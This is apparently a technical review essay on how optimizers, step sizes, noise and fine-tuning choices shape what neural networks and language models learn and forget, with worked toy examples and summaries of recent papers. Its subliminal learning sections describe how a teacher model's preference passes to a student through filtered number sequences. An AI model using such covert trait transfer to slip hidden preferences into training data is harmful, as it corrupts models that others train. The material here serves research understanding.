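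The direction changes much later than the updates do. For step sizes that shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, the updates change after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/ε), but reaching a given Euclidean margin larger than that of max-norm solutions takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. PyTorch sets ε to 10⁻⁸ by default, so a run can end long before the direction changes. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, find that batch size also matters. On some datasets, Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin solution, whereas Adam on the full dataset favors the max-norm one.

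## How step size, noise and curvature choose among solutions in neural networks

Gradient descent on a linear model ends at the perfect fit nearest its start because every update is a weighted sum of the same training inputs. In a neural network, the possible update directions depend on the current weights, so they change during training. The nearest-solution rule then becomes an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how far the weights move, how large the steps are and how noisy the updates are.

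### A model with two weights

The smallest example multiplies two weights, u and v, and the desired output is 1:

$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2,\qquad \nabla L=(uv-1)\,(v,\,u).$$

The perfect solutions form the curve uv = 1. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps u² − v² constant:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u^2-v^2)=2u(1-uv)v-2v(1-uv)u=0.$$

From (4, 0), this difference stays at 16. Since uv = 1 at the endpoint, gradient flow ends at (4.008, 0.250). The nearest perfect solution is (4.015, 0.249), so the rule is almost right. It is less accurate from (0.5, 0), where gradient flow ends at (1.06, 0.94) and the nearest solution is (1.15, 0.87).

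### Lazy and rich regimes

The two starts differ in how much the gradient of the model's output changes. Near its starting weights $w_0$, any smooth model f is approximately linear in its weights:

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)^\top(w-w_0).$$

The entries of $\nabla_w f$, called features, play the role of the inputs of a linear model. If the features stay close to their starting values, training is in the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, and the nearest-solution rule holds approximately. In the rich regime, the features change substantially. When training starts at (4, 0), the features go from (0, 4) to (0.25, 4.01), which is close to lazy. When it starts at (0.5, 0), they go from (0, 0.5) to (0.94, 1.06).

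Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the whole transition for a diagonal linear network. This model computes β·x, as linear regression does, but each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights:

$$\beta_i=w_{+,i}^2-w_{-,i}^2.$$

All weights start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero. Gradient flow multiplies $w_{+,i}$ by some factor and divides $w_{-,i}$ by the same factor. The logarithm of that factor is a weighted sum of the i-th entries of the training inputs, so the result is

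$$\beta_i=2\alpha^2\sinh\big((X^\top a)_i\big)$$

for some list of numbers a, one for each training example. For the earlier data point with input (1, 2) and output 1, this gives:

| Starting scale α | Coefficients at the end |
|---|---|
| tends to infinity | (0.2, 0.4) |
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) |
| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) |
| tends to 0 | (0, 0.5) |

When α is large, the argument of sinh is small, so sinh is nearly linear and the coefficients stay nearly proportional to their arguments. The network then finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean length. When α is small, the argument has to be large. Since sinh grows exponentially, the coefficient with the larger argument gets almost all of the weight, and the network finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

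The regime affects how many examples are needed to predict well on new data. When only r of d true coefficients are nonzero, Woodworth and colleagues note that the rich limit needs a number of examples proportional to r log d, whereas the lazy solution needs a number proportional to d. But the rich limit is hard to reach. Under their bounds, getting close to it requires an exponentially small α, while a moderately large α is enough for the lazy solution.

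The two-weight model is a diagonal network whose layers have separate weights. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula to such networks, again with all coefficients starting at zero. It replaces α² with (u² + v²)/2, where u and v are the weights' starting values. Training is therefore lazy if one weight starts large, even if the other starts at zero.

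These results are exact because gradient flow on the weights is equivalent to mirror descent on the coefficients. For example, if a coefficient is the square of one weight, gradient flow changes it by the multiplicative rule from the previous section. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives general conditions for the equivalence. Azulay and colleagues report that the equivalence fails for ordinary fully connected networks, even without any nonlinearity between layers. They found a way around this in some special cases, but no known measure of distance predicts the endpoint for neural networks in general.

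### Step size and sharpness

In linear regression, the step size doesn't affect which solution training converges to, because the loss has the same curvature at every solution. In the two-weight model, the curvature differs between solutions.

Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss at a point, given by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian (the loss's matrix of second derivatives). At a perfect solution of the two-weight model, sharpness equals u² + v². The flattest solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with sharpness 2. Gradient flow from (4, 0) ends at a solution with sharpness 16.1.

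Near a solution, each step multiplies the error uv − 1 by about 1 − η(u² + v²). If η is larger than 2/16.1, or about 0.124, this factor is below −1 and the error grows from step to step. Gradient descent then can't settle at that endpoint. Where it goes instead follows from an exact formula. With $r_t=u_tv_t-1$ for the error at step t,

$$u_{t+1}^2-v_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2r_t^2)\,(u_t^2-v_t^2).$$

Gradient flow conserves this difference, but real steps shrink it as long as the error is neither zero nor extremely large. Shrinking it makes u and v more equal in size and so leads to flatter solutions. The error stops growing once the sharpness is below 2/η. Calculating the steps from (4, 0) gives:

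| Step size η | 2/η | Endpoint (u, v) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| tends to 0 | none | (4.01, 0.25) | 16.1 |
| 0.1 | 20 | (3.98, 0.25) | 15.9 |
| 0.13 | 15.4 | (3.68, 0.27) | 13.6 |
| 0.15 | 13.3 | (2.99, 0.33) | 9.1 |
| 0.2 | 10 | (−0.91, −1.09) | 2.0 |

All five solutions produce the output 1. But suppose a second task also uses u, through another weight that this training doesn't change. That task's output would hardly change with a step size of 0.1, fall by a quarter with 0.15, and flip sign with 0.2.

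Sharpness also changes as real networks train. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness tends to keep rising while it is below 2/η, an effect called progressive sharpening. The effect is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Once sharpness reaches 2/η, it hovers around that value, a regime called the edge of stability. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains the hovering by assuming progressive sharpening, but does not explain why sharpness rises.

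### Drift caused by noisy labels

Noise can move the weights along the set of solutions even with small steps. Suppose that at each step the desired output in the two-weight model is 1 plus or minus σ, chosen at random. The formula for u² − v² still holds if $r_t$ is the error relative to the noisy label. The noise keeps this error from settling at zero, and the squared error averages about σ², so each step multiplies u² − v² by about 1 − η²σ² on average. Because the formula squares the error, positive and negative noise both shrink the difference.

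This drift is slow. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, a run from (4, 0) reaches the noise level within about 20 steps, but halving u² − v² takes about 650,000 steps. If training continues long enough, the weights approach (1, 1), the flattest solution with positive weights.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, found the general rule for networks trained with squared error and noisy labels. A solution with zero training error attracts nearby weights only if it is a local minimum, among such solutions, of

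$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_w f(w,x_i)\|^2.$$

In the two-weight model this is u² + v². In general it is proportional to the sum of all the loss's curvatures at the solution. The noise makes the weights bounce across the valley of solutions. Where the valley is narrower, its walls are steeper, and on average they push the bouncing weights toward the wider part. No force opposes movement along the valley floor, so the small pushes add up.

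In one experiment, they trained a model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. The training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise, but the error on new measurements fell to zero only with label noise, and much later. They also fitted small networks to 12 points on a plane. The fitted curves varied considerably with the initialization when there was no label noise, and adding it made them simpler and much more alike.

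The theory in that paper is local. It covers about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps, in which the weights move a distance of only about $\eta^{0.4}$. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, chained many such local analyses together. They proved that training comes close to a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of the loss plus a penalty on curvature. The weight of the penalty is ησ²/B, where B is the number of examples per step. An eigenvalue h of the Hessian contributes

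$$\frac h4+\frac{\eta h^2}{16}+\frac{\eta^2h^3}{48}+\cdots$$

to the penalty, so larger steps penalize large curvatures more than proportionally.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to other kinds of noise and to about $\eta^{-2}$ steps, long enough for the drift to move the weights noticeably. For diagonal networks, they proved that label noise eventually overcomes the influence of a lazy start of any size and leads SGD to a sparse solution. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) adds, under its own assumptions, that training with very small steps also reaches the zero-loss set from points with positive loss.

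Choosing random examples at each step does not have the same effect if the model can fit all of them perfectly, because at a perfect fit every example has zero gradient, so the noise disappears and the weights stop moving. Language models can't fit their data this well, because the same words can have different continuations. Blanc and colleagues point out that noisy labels are equivalent to a dataset with contradictory copies of each example, and suggest that hard-to-fit data might produce a similar drift. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (2022) finds that ordinary sampling noise can act like a term added to the loss that favors flatness.

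Even so, this drift is probably too slow to matter much in fine-tuning. With a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁵, $\eta^{-2}$ is 2.5 billion steps, while the fine-tuning run in the previous section took 957. The comparison is rough because the theory is for gradient descent and Adam rescales its updates.

### Fine-tuning to the same loss with different step sizes

Step size does matter in fine-tuning. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models with about one billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. For each model they tried a range of learning rates, the usual name for step sizes in this field. They used AdamW without weight decay and kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. Training continued until the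 loss on held-out conversations stopped improving, for at most 30,000 steps.

They measured the models' other abilities by accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense. Accuracy fell in every model. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had lost more accuracy. Progress on the new task therefore does not determine how much a model forgets. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, most of the drop in accuracy came early, and accuracy then stayed about constant.

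Rofin and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal features rotated. They found the directions in which a given layer's activations varied most, in both the base model and the fine-tuned model. They then took the mean angle between the two sets of directions, which is zero if the sets span the same space. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. For Gemma 3, they checked this measure against sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features, and the results agreed almost perfectly.

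They explain this by comparing how a single step changes the loss and the angle. They evaluated the model at points partway along each of the first 100 updates. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, but the loss fell more slowly the further the model moved along an update. For example, suppose that moving a distance α lowers the loss by α − α²/2 and rotates the features by α. If every step followed this rule, ten steps of 0.1 would rotate the features by 1 and lower the loss by 0.95. One step of 1 would rotate them by the same amount but lower the loss by only 0.5. Larger steps therefore need more rotation to reach the same loss. This reasoning assumes that the rotations add up across steps, although some could cancel.

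They reproduced the effect in a diagonal network with 100 coefficients. The pretrained network used coefficients 23 to 66, and the new task needed 0 to 45. The new task had fewer training examples than the network had coefficients, so many solutions fitted the examples perfectly. Large steps mostly erased the coefficients that only pretraining had used, while small steps kept the network closer to its pretrained state. They connect this to a theoretical result that large steps act like starting from smaller weights, which pushes training into the rich regime.

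The new data does involve the erased coefficients, because if their inputs did not vary in it, their gradients would be zero and no step size would change them. The true answer for the new task also sets these coefficients to zero, so erasing them is part of learning that task well. In this example, small steps preserve the old features partly by learning the new task less accurately on unseen inputs. For the language models, the paper reports mainly training loss and does not recommend how to balance forgetting against performance on new conversations.

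### Catastrophic overtraining

More pretraining can also make a model forget more. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on standard tests. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not find it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

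To study the cause, they pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model was trained on, the more the noise damaged its predictions on the original kind of text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. At first the benefit of more pretraining outweighed the extra damage, but eventually the damage grew faster. When they instead chose the best learning rate for each new task, more pretraining still eventually worsened performance on the original kind of text for some tasks but not others.

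They explain the growing sensitivity with a two-layer linear network that learns its features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the pretraining loss by s², but it also adds a direction in which changing the weights does harm. If noise of variance γ² is added to each weight, learning the feature increases the expected damage by at least 2dγ²s, where d is the total number of features. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one makes the network worse after the noise is added.

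Rofin and colleagues propose a different cause, the decay of the learning rate during pretraining. If training stays near the edge of stability, a smaller η raises the limit of 2/η, so sharpness can grow. An ordinary fine-tuning step is then large relative to the curvature. The two-weight model shows the same effect. With η = 0.13, training from (4, 0) changes u by 8 percent, while training from (3, 0), where the loss is flatter, changes it by about 0.25 percent.

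Computing the true sharpness of a large model takes too much compute, so they estimated it from how much the model's predictions changed when they added slight noise to the weights. In a model with 14 million weights, this estimate closely followed the true value. They applied it to saved versions of five larger models. Two of these, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when it began to fall. In SmolLM3, the forgetting and feature rotation measured after 500 steps of fine-tuning also jumped at that point in pretraining.

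The timing supports their account, but a direct test does not. They continued pretraining SmolLM3 from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with the rate decaying to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching datasets disturbed it, and they acknowledge that they have not established causation. It is also uncertain how far the edge-of-stability theory applies to language models, which are trained on random batches with optimizers that adapt to curvature.

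The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the small models of Springer and colleagues all ended pretraining with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, so the decay may still contribute. Separating the two causes would require varying the number of tokens and the length of the decay independently.

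## Why behavior changes on inputs that training never used

Gradient descent often ends near its starting weights, but the model's behavior can still change a great deal. An output depends on many weights, so small changes to each add up. Suppose a linear model has a million weights, and its only training input is a list of a million ones, on which the output has to rise by 1. Gradient descent raises every weight by one millionth, which moves the weight vector a distance of only 0.001. Yet the output rises by 0.5 on any new input that is half ones and half zeros.

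### The kernel formula

For a linear model, the nearest-solution formula also gives the change in the output on any new input x:

$$\Delta f(x)=x^\top X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}(b-Xw_0)=K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}e.$$

Here e = b − Xw₀ lists the errors on the training examples before training. The kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′ measures the similarity of two inputs. K(x, X) lists the new input's similarity to each training input, and K(X, X) is the table of similarities among the training inputs.

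The formula also holds approximately for a neural network in the lazy regime, if the gradients of the output replace the inputs:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(w_0,x)^\top\,\nabla_w f(w_0,x').$$

Under the neural tangent kernel, two inputs are similar if the same weight changes raise the output on both, even if a person sees no resemblance between them.

For example, suppose a linear model has weights (0, 1) and one training input, (1, 1), whose target rises from 1 to 3. The error and K(X, X) are both 2, so the output on a new input changes by that input's similarity to (1, 1). The weights end at (1, 2).

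| Input | Similarity to (1, 1) | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With several training inputs, the inverse matrix accounts for the overlap among them, and the result is harder to guess. Suppose a second training example requires the output on (1, 0) to stay at 0. Only the weights (0, 3) fit both examples. Training on the first example alone left the output on (1, −1) at −1, but also keeping the output on (1, 0) at 0 lowers it to −3.

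The same reasoning applies to a model with several outputs. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, study a network whose shared layers compute features g(x), from which two separate output layers compute z = W_z g and h = W_h g. Training h on one input x′ changes z on another input x through the kernel

$$K_{zh}(x,x')=W_z\,J_g(x)\,J_g(x')^\top\,W_h^\top,$$

where J_g contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the shared weights. The two output layers have no weights in common, so the whole effect passes through the shared layers.

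### Feature distortion

The kernel formula assumes that the gradients stay fixed during training. When they change, a prediction can be wrong because training left part of the network unchanged. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to adapt a pretrained network to a new task. Linear probing trains only a new output layer, called the head, on top of the pretrained features. Full fine-tuning trains the head and the features together.

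A model with three weights shows the difference. Its output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the head. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, and v starts at zero. The correct answer is 2(x₁ + x₂), and the only training input is (1, 0), with target 2.

Linear probing raises v to 2, which also gives the correct output on (0, 1). Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ but not b₂, whose gradient is zero because x₂ = 0 in the training data. With infinitely small steps, v² − b₁² stays at −1, much as u² − v² stayed constant in the two-weight model. Training therefore stops at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Their product is 2, so the training example fits, but the output on (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2. Because b₁ grew, a smaller head v was enough to fit the training example, and that v is too small for the unchanged b₂.

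Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for the model f(x) = vᵀBx with k features, squared error and infinitely small steps. As in linear regression, Bu stays the same for every direction u orthogonal to the training inputs. If R is the root-mean-square error on the new kind of input, then at every moment of training

$$R\ \ge\ \sqrt{s}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2}-\varepsilon\right),\qquad \varphi^2=\big|(v_0^\top v_*)^2-(v_*^\top v_*)^2\big|.$$

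The symbols have the following meanings:

- φ measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the correct head v*, and w* stands for the correct weights of the whole model.
- ε is the error in the pretrained features.
- c is positive if every direction that the pretrained features use lies at least partly outside the span of the training inputs.
- s is positive if the new inputs vary in every direction.

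In the proof, the features outside the training data have not changed, so predicting well there requires a head close to v*. A head that starts far from v* must move a lot to get there, and the features on the training inputs then also change a lot, which causes errors on those inputs. The model therefore gets some inputs wrong whether or not the head gets close to v*, and stopping early does not help.

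The bound compares the fine-tuned model's outputs with the right answer, not with the model's earlier behavior. It is informative only when the starting head is poor, since φ = 0 makes it vacuous. Language models fine-tuned to produce text usually keep their pretrained output layer, so the theorem fits them less well than it fits an image classifier with a new head. Because the bound depends on the starting head, Kumar and colleagues propose training the head first and then fine-tuning everything. In the three-weight example, the second stage would have no error left to correct, so the weights would not change.

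They tested this on image classifiers with six training sets and ten test sets of a different kind. For example, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were:

| Method | New images like the training set | Images of a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

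Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The other two were close replicas of the training sets. Even with its learning rate and stopping point chosen on the shifted data, fine-tuning reached only 61.3 percent accuracy, against 67.1 for probing. Probing's advantage depends on good pretrained features, as the theory predicts. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning beat probing on shifted images of animals, 71 percent to 66.

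Their direct measurement of distortion is less clear. On the animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of images by 0.0188 on average and those of the shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images' features moved less, as predicted, but only by 11 percent, whereas the theorem describes directions in which the features don't move at all. Training the head first cut both movements to about 0.001, which is stronger evidence that the untrained head causes most of the change.

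### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from data unrelated to that preference, which they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a "teacher" model is told that it loves cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers. A "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may then name the cat far more often than it did before training.

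They also proved a theorem about it. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. Let J contain the derivatives of the outputs on the student's training inputs with respect to the weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs on those inputs differ from the student's by JΔ. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write one gradient step toward the teacher's outputs as

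$$\delta=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta^\top\delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If Δ was a gradient step of size $\eta_T$ on some loss, the student's step changes that loss by about −(η/η_T)‖JΔ‖², so the student gets better at the teacher's task without seeing any of that task's data.

The theorem has four conditions:

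- Teacher and student share their starting weights.
- The teacher has taken only a small step, down the gradient of its own loss.
- The student also takes only a small step.
- The outputs that the student copies respond to the teacher's movement. If JΔ = 0, the student does not move.

In the earlier linear example, a teacher that starts with weights (0, 1) and learns to output 2 on the input (1, 0) ends with weights (2, 1). It now outputs 3 on (1, 1). A student that starts with the same original weights and learns to copy this one output goes through the training in the table above and ends at (1, 2). Its output on (1, 0) rises from 0 to 1, halfway to the teacher's 2. But its output on (0, 1) rises from 1 to 2, while the teacher's is still 1. The guarantee covers only the loss on which the teacher trained, so the student's other behaviors can move away from the teacher's.

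Shared weights matter too. If the student starts at (0, 5), its output on (1, 1) is 5, so copying the teacher lowers both weights by 1. Its output on (1, 0) then falls from 0 to −1, away from the teacher's 2.

Real training takes many steps, which the theorem does not cover. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the multi-step case with small networks that have ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns the digits, and the student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students classified 55.3 percent of real digits correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

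At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would improve digit classification. The gradients pointed partly the same way in 78 percent of steps, but the average cosine between them was only 0.0075. Removing this small overlap from each update reduced accuracy to 10.1 percent, while the student matched the extra outputs just as well. A temporary penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs reduced accuracy only to 49.0 percent.

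How much of a teacher's change transfers to the student depends on how much of it shows up in the outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen trained networks on digits and pictures of clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student copied only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. Small convolutional networks transferred almost none of the confusion. A fully connected network with four hidden units transferred about 41 percent of it, and wider ones transferred less. The kernel between two tasks can therefore be close to zero even when the tasks share a network.

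### Subliminal learning in language models

The evidence from language models is contradictory. Nief and colleagues found transfer when they trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and training all the weights eliminated it. Transfer also depended on context. With one adapter, 50.4 percent of the model's answers named the wolf when the test used the same system prompt (standing instruction) as training, but only 12.9 percent did when the system prompt was empty. Before training, the rate was 8.9 percent.

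*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer from full fine-tuning in three chat models, and none from plain stochastic gradient descent. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer in a model with 160 million weights, using full fine-tuning and plain stochastic gradient descent together.

The source of the teacher's preference may explain part of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues used an instruction to give the teacher its preference, so the teacher's weights equal the student's and Δ is zero. The theorem does not cover that case. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers, as the theorem assumes, but their models also differ from Nief and colleagues' in size and training.

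Researchers also disagree about shared initialization. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is necessary, and Li and colleagues found it so in digit networks. Tang and colleagues varied it in small language models and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student:

| What teacher and student share | Share of students above all controls | Median increase among those, in percentage points |
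|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initialization only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer is well above chance even in the last row, so it doesn't require shared initialization, but it is much weaker without it. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that shared initialization is sufficient when its other conditions hold. Some of the transfer probably works differently, since 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in these models when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies.

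Limiting how far a model can move during training can make its unrelated behavior change more. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students trained on a teacher's numbers typically did not pick up the teacher's preference under full fine-tuning, but could pick it up strongly with low-rank adapters or explicit penalties. The researchers suggest that these restrictions favor simple solutions. For a student with few ways to change, adopting the teacher's preference may be the simplest way to reproduce the teacher's numbers.

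### Feature interference

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, offer a more specific account of why fine-tuning on a narrow task damages general abilities. It starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions. An internal state h is a sum of feature directions $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and reading off one feature also picks up the others:

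$$f_i^\top h=a_i\,\|f_i\|^2+\sum_{j\ne i}a_j\,f_i^\top f_j.$$

The sum on the right is interference. Pretraining data is diverse, so any two features rarely occur together, and the model can keep interference low by making their directions nearly orthogonal. In narrow fine-tuning data, the same few features repeatedly occur together, and according to the theory, the model merges them into one direction.

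Suppose features a and b merge, and a later input contains only a. The merged direction represents that input as half a and half b. If the correct next word depends on a and a wrong one depends just as strongly on b, the correct word's lead falls from 1 to 0. Any other advantage for the wrong word then changes the prediction.

The last step of this argument is sound, because a large enough shift in the internal state will change the predicted word. Whether fine-tuning merges features in the first place is less certain. For two features that always occur together with strength 1 and importance I, Chen and colleagues use the loss

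$$I\,(1-\|f_a\|^2-f_a^\top f_b)^2+I\,(1-\|f_b\|^2-f_a^\top f_b)^2.$$

They then set the lengths to about 1. If the lengths can vary, this loss has ties. It is zero for any two directions of equal length r at an angle θ, provided that r²(1 + cos θ) = 1:

| Angle | Length of each | Reading of b when only a is present |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.82 | 1/3 |
| 0° (merged) | 0.71 | 1/2 |

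Gradient descent from a nearly orthogonal start would stop near the first row, so another term has to break the tie. In the paper, merging frees a direction, which reduces interference with other features. This matters only if the model has too few directions for its features. But the paper weights the reduction by how often the other features are active, and narrow data rarely activates most of them. The pressure to merge must therefore come mainly from other features that the narrow task uses.

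Two more assumptions are open to doubt. The theory takes its loss from small models that learn to reconstruct their own features, whereas fine-tuning a language model rewards correct next-word predictions and penalizes interference only when it affects those predictions. The theory also gives each feature its own row of "virtual" weights, which training can adjust separately. Chen and colleagues describe this one-to-one match as idealized. Real weights serve many features at once, so gradient descent may be unable to merge two features without disturbing others.

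A training loss based on the theory reportedly preserves general abilities better than existing methods across three model families and 14 tasks. This is weak evidence for merging, because the loss directly limits how far the scores of competing words can drift, which should help regardless of what causes the drift.

Other mechanisms can cause similar damage. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that fine-tuning on new features can increase attention to the wrong features in the original data faster than attention to the right ones. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on one task harms performance on a second task more when the two use more of the same components. This correlation is consistent with feature interference,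 but the kernel formula also predicts that tasks with shared weights affect each other even without merging.

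## What the exact KL-penalized optimum keeps from the reference model

Shared weights make it hard to predict how fine-tuning will change a language model, but for reward training with a KL penalty, a short formula gives the optimal model. The formula shows which of the reference model's behaviors remain at the optimum. It applies only to the prompts used in training, and only if training reaches the optimum.

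### The closed form

For a prompt x and an answer y, let r(x, y) be the reward and π(y|x) the probability that the model gives that answer. The reference model's probability is π_ref(y|x), and β > 0 is the weight of the penalty. On each training prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Without the KL penalty, maximizing expected reward is a linear program. Its variables are the probabilities of the possible answers, which must be nonnegative and add up to 1, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Each corner of the feasible region is a model that always gives the same answer. If several answers share the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability among them is optimal.

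The penalty breaks this tie. To find the optimum, define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only if π = π*, so π* is the only optimum. *DreOPD* (2026) gives this proof for bounded rewards and notes that π* has the same support as the reference model, meaning that exactly the same answers are possible under both.

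As β goes to zero, answers with less than the highest reward lose all their probability, and the best answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. This is the distribution on the optimal face with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. The multiplicative update in linear regression also ended at the solution with the smallest entropy divergence from its start. Interior-point methods, like the KL penalty, pick out one point of the optimal face by adding a term of shrinking weight, but their logarithmic barrier leads to the center of the face instead of the reference model's proportions.

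### Answers with equal rewards keep their odds

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_2|x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 for any β. Suppose the reward for an arithmetic problem depends only on the final number, and the reference model gives a certain polite solution three times as often as a certain curt one. If both are correct, the polite one is still three times as likely at the optimum.

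The same holds for all the answers at one reward level. The formula multiplies each of their probabilities by the same factor, so the distribution within the level doesn't change. Only the total probability of each level can change. When correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a single number therefore describes everything that the optimum changes on a given prompt. If the reference model is correct with probability q, the optimal model is correct with probability

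$$\sigma\Big(\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac1\beta\Big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

as *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. For q = 0.5 and β = 0.5, this is 0.88.

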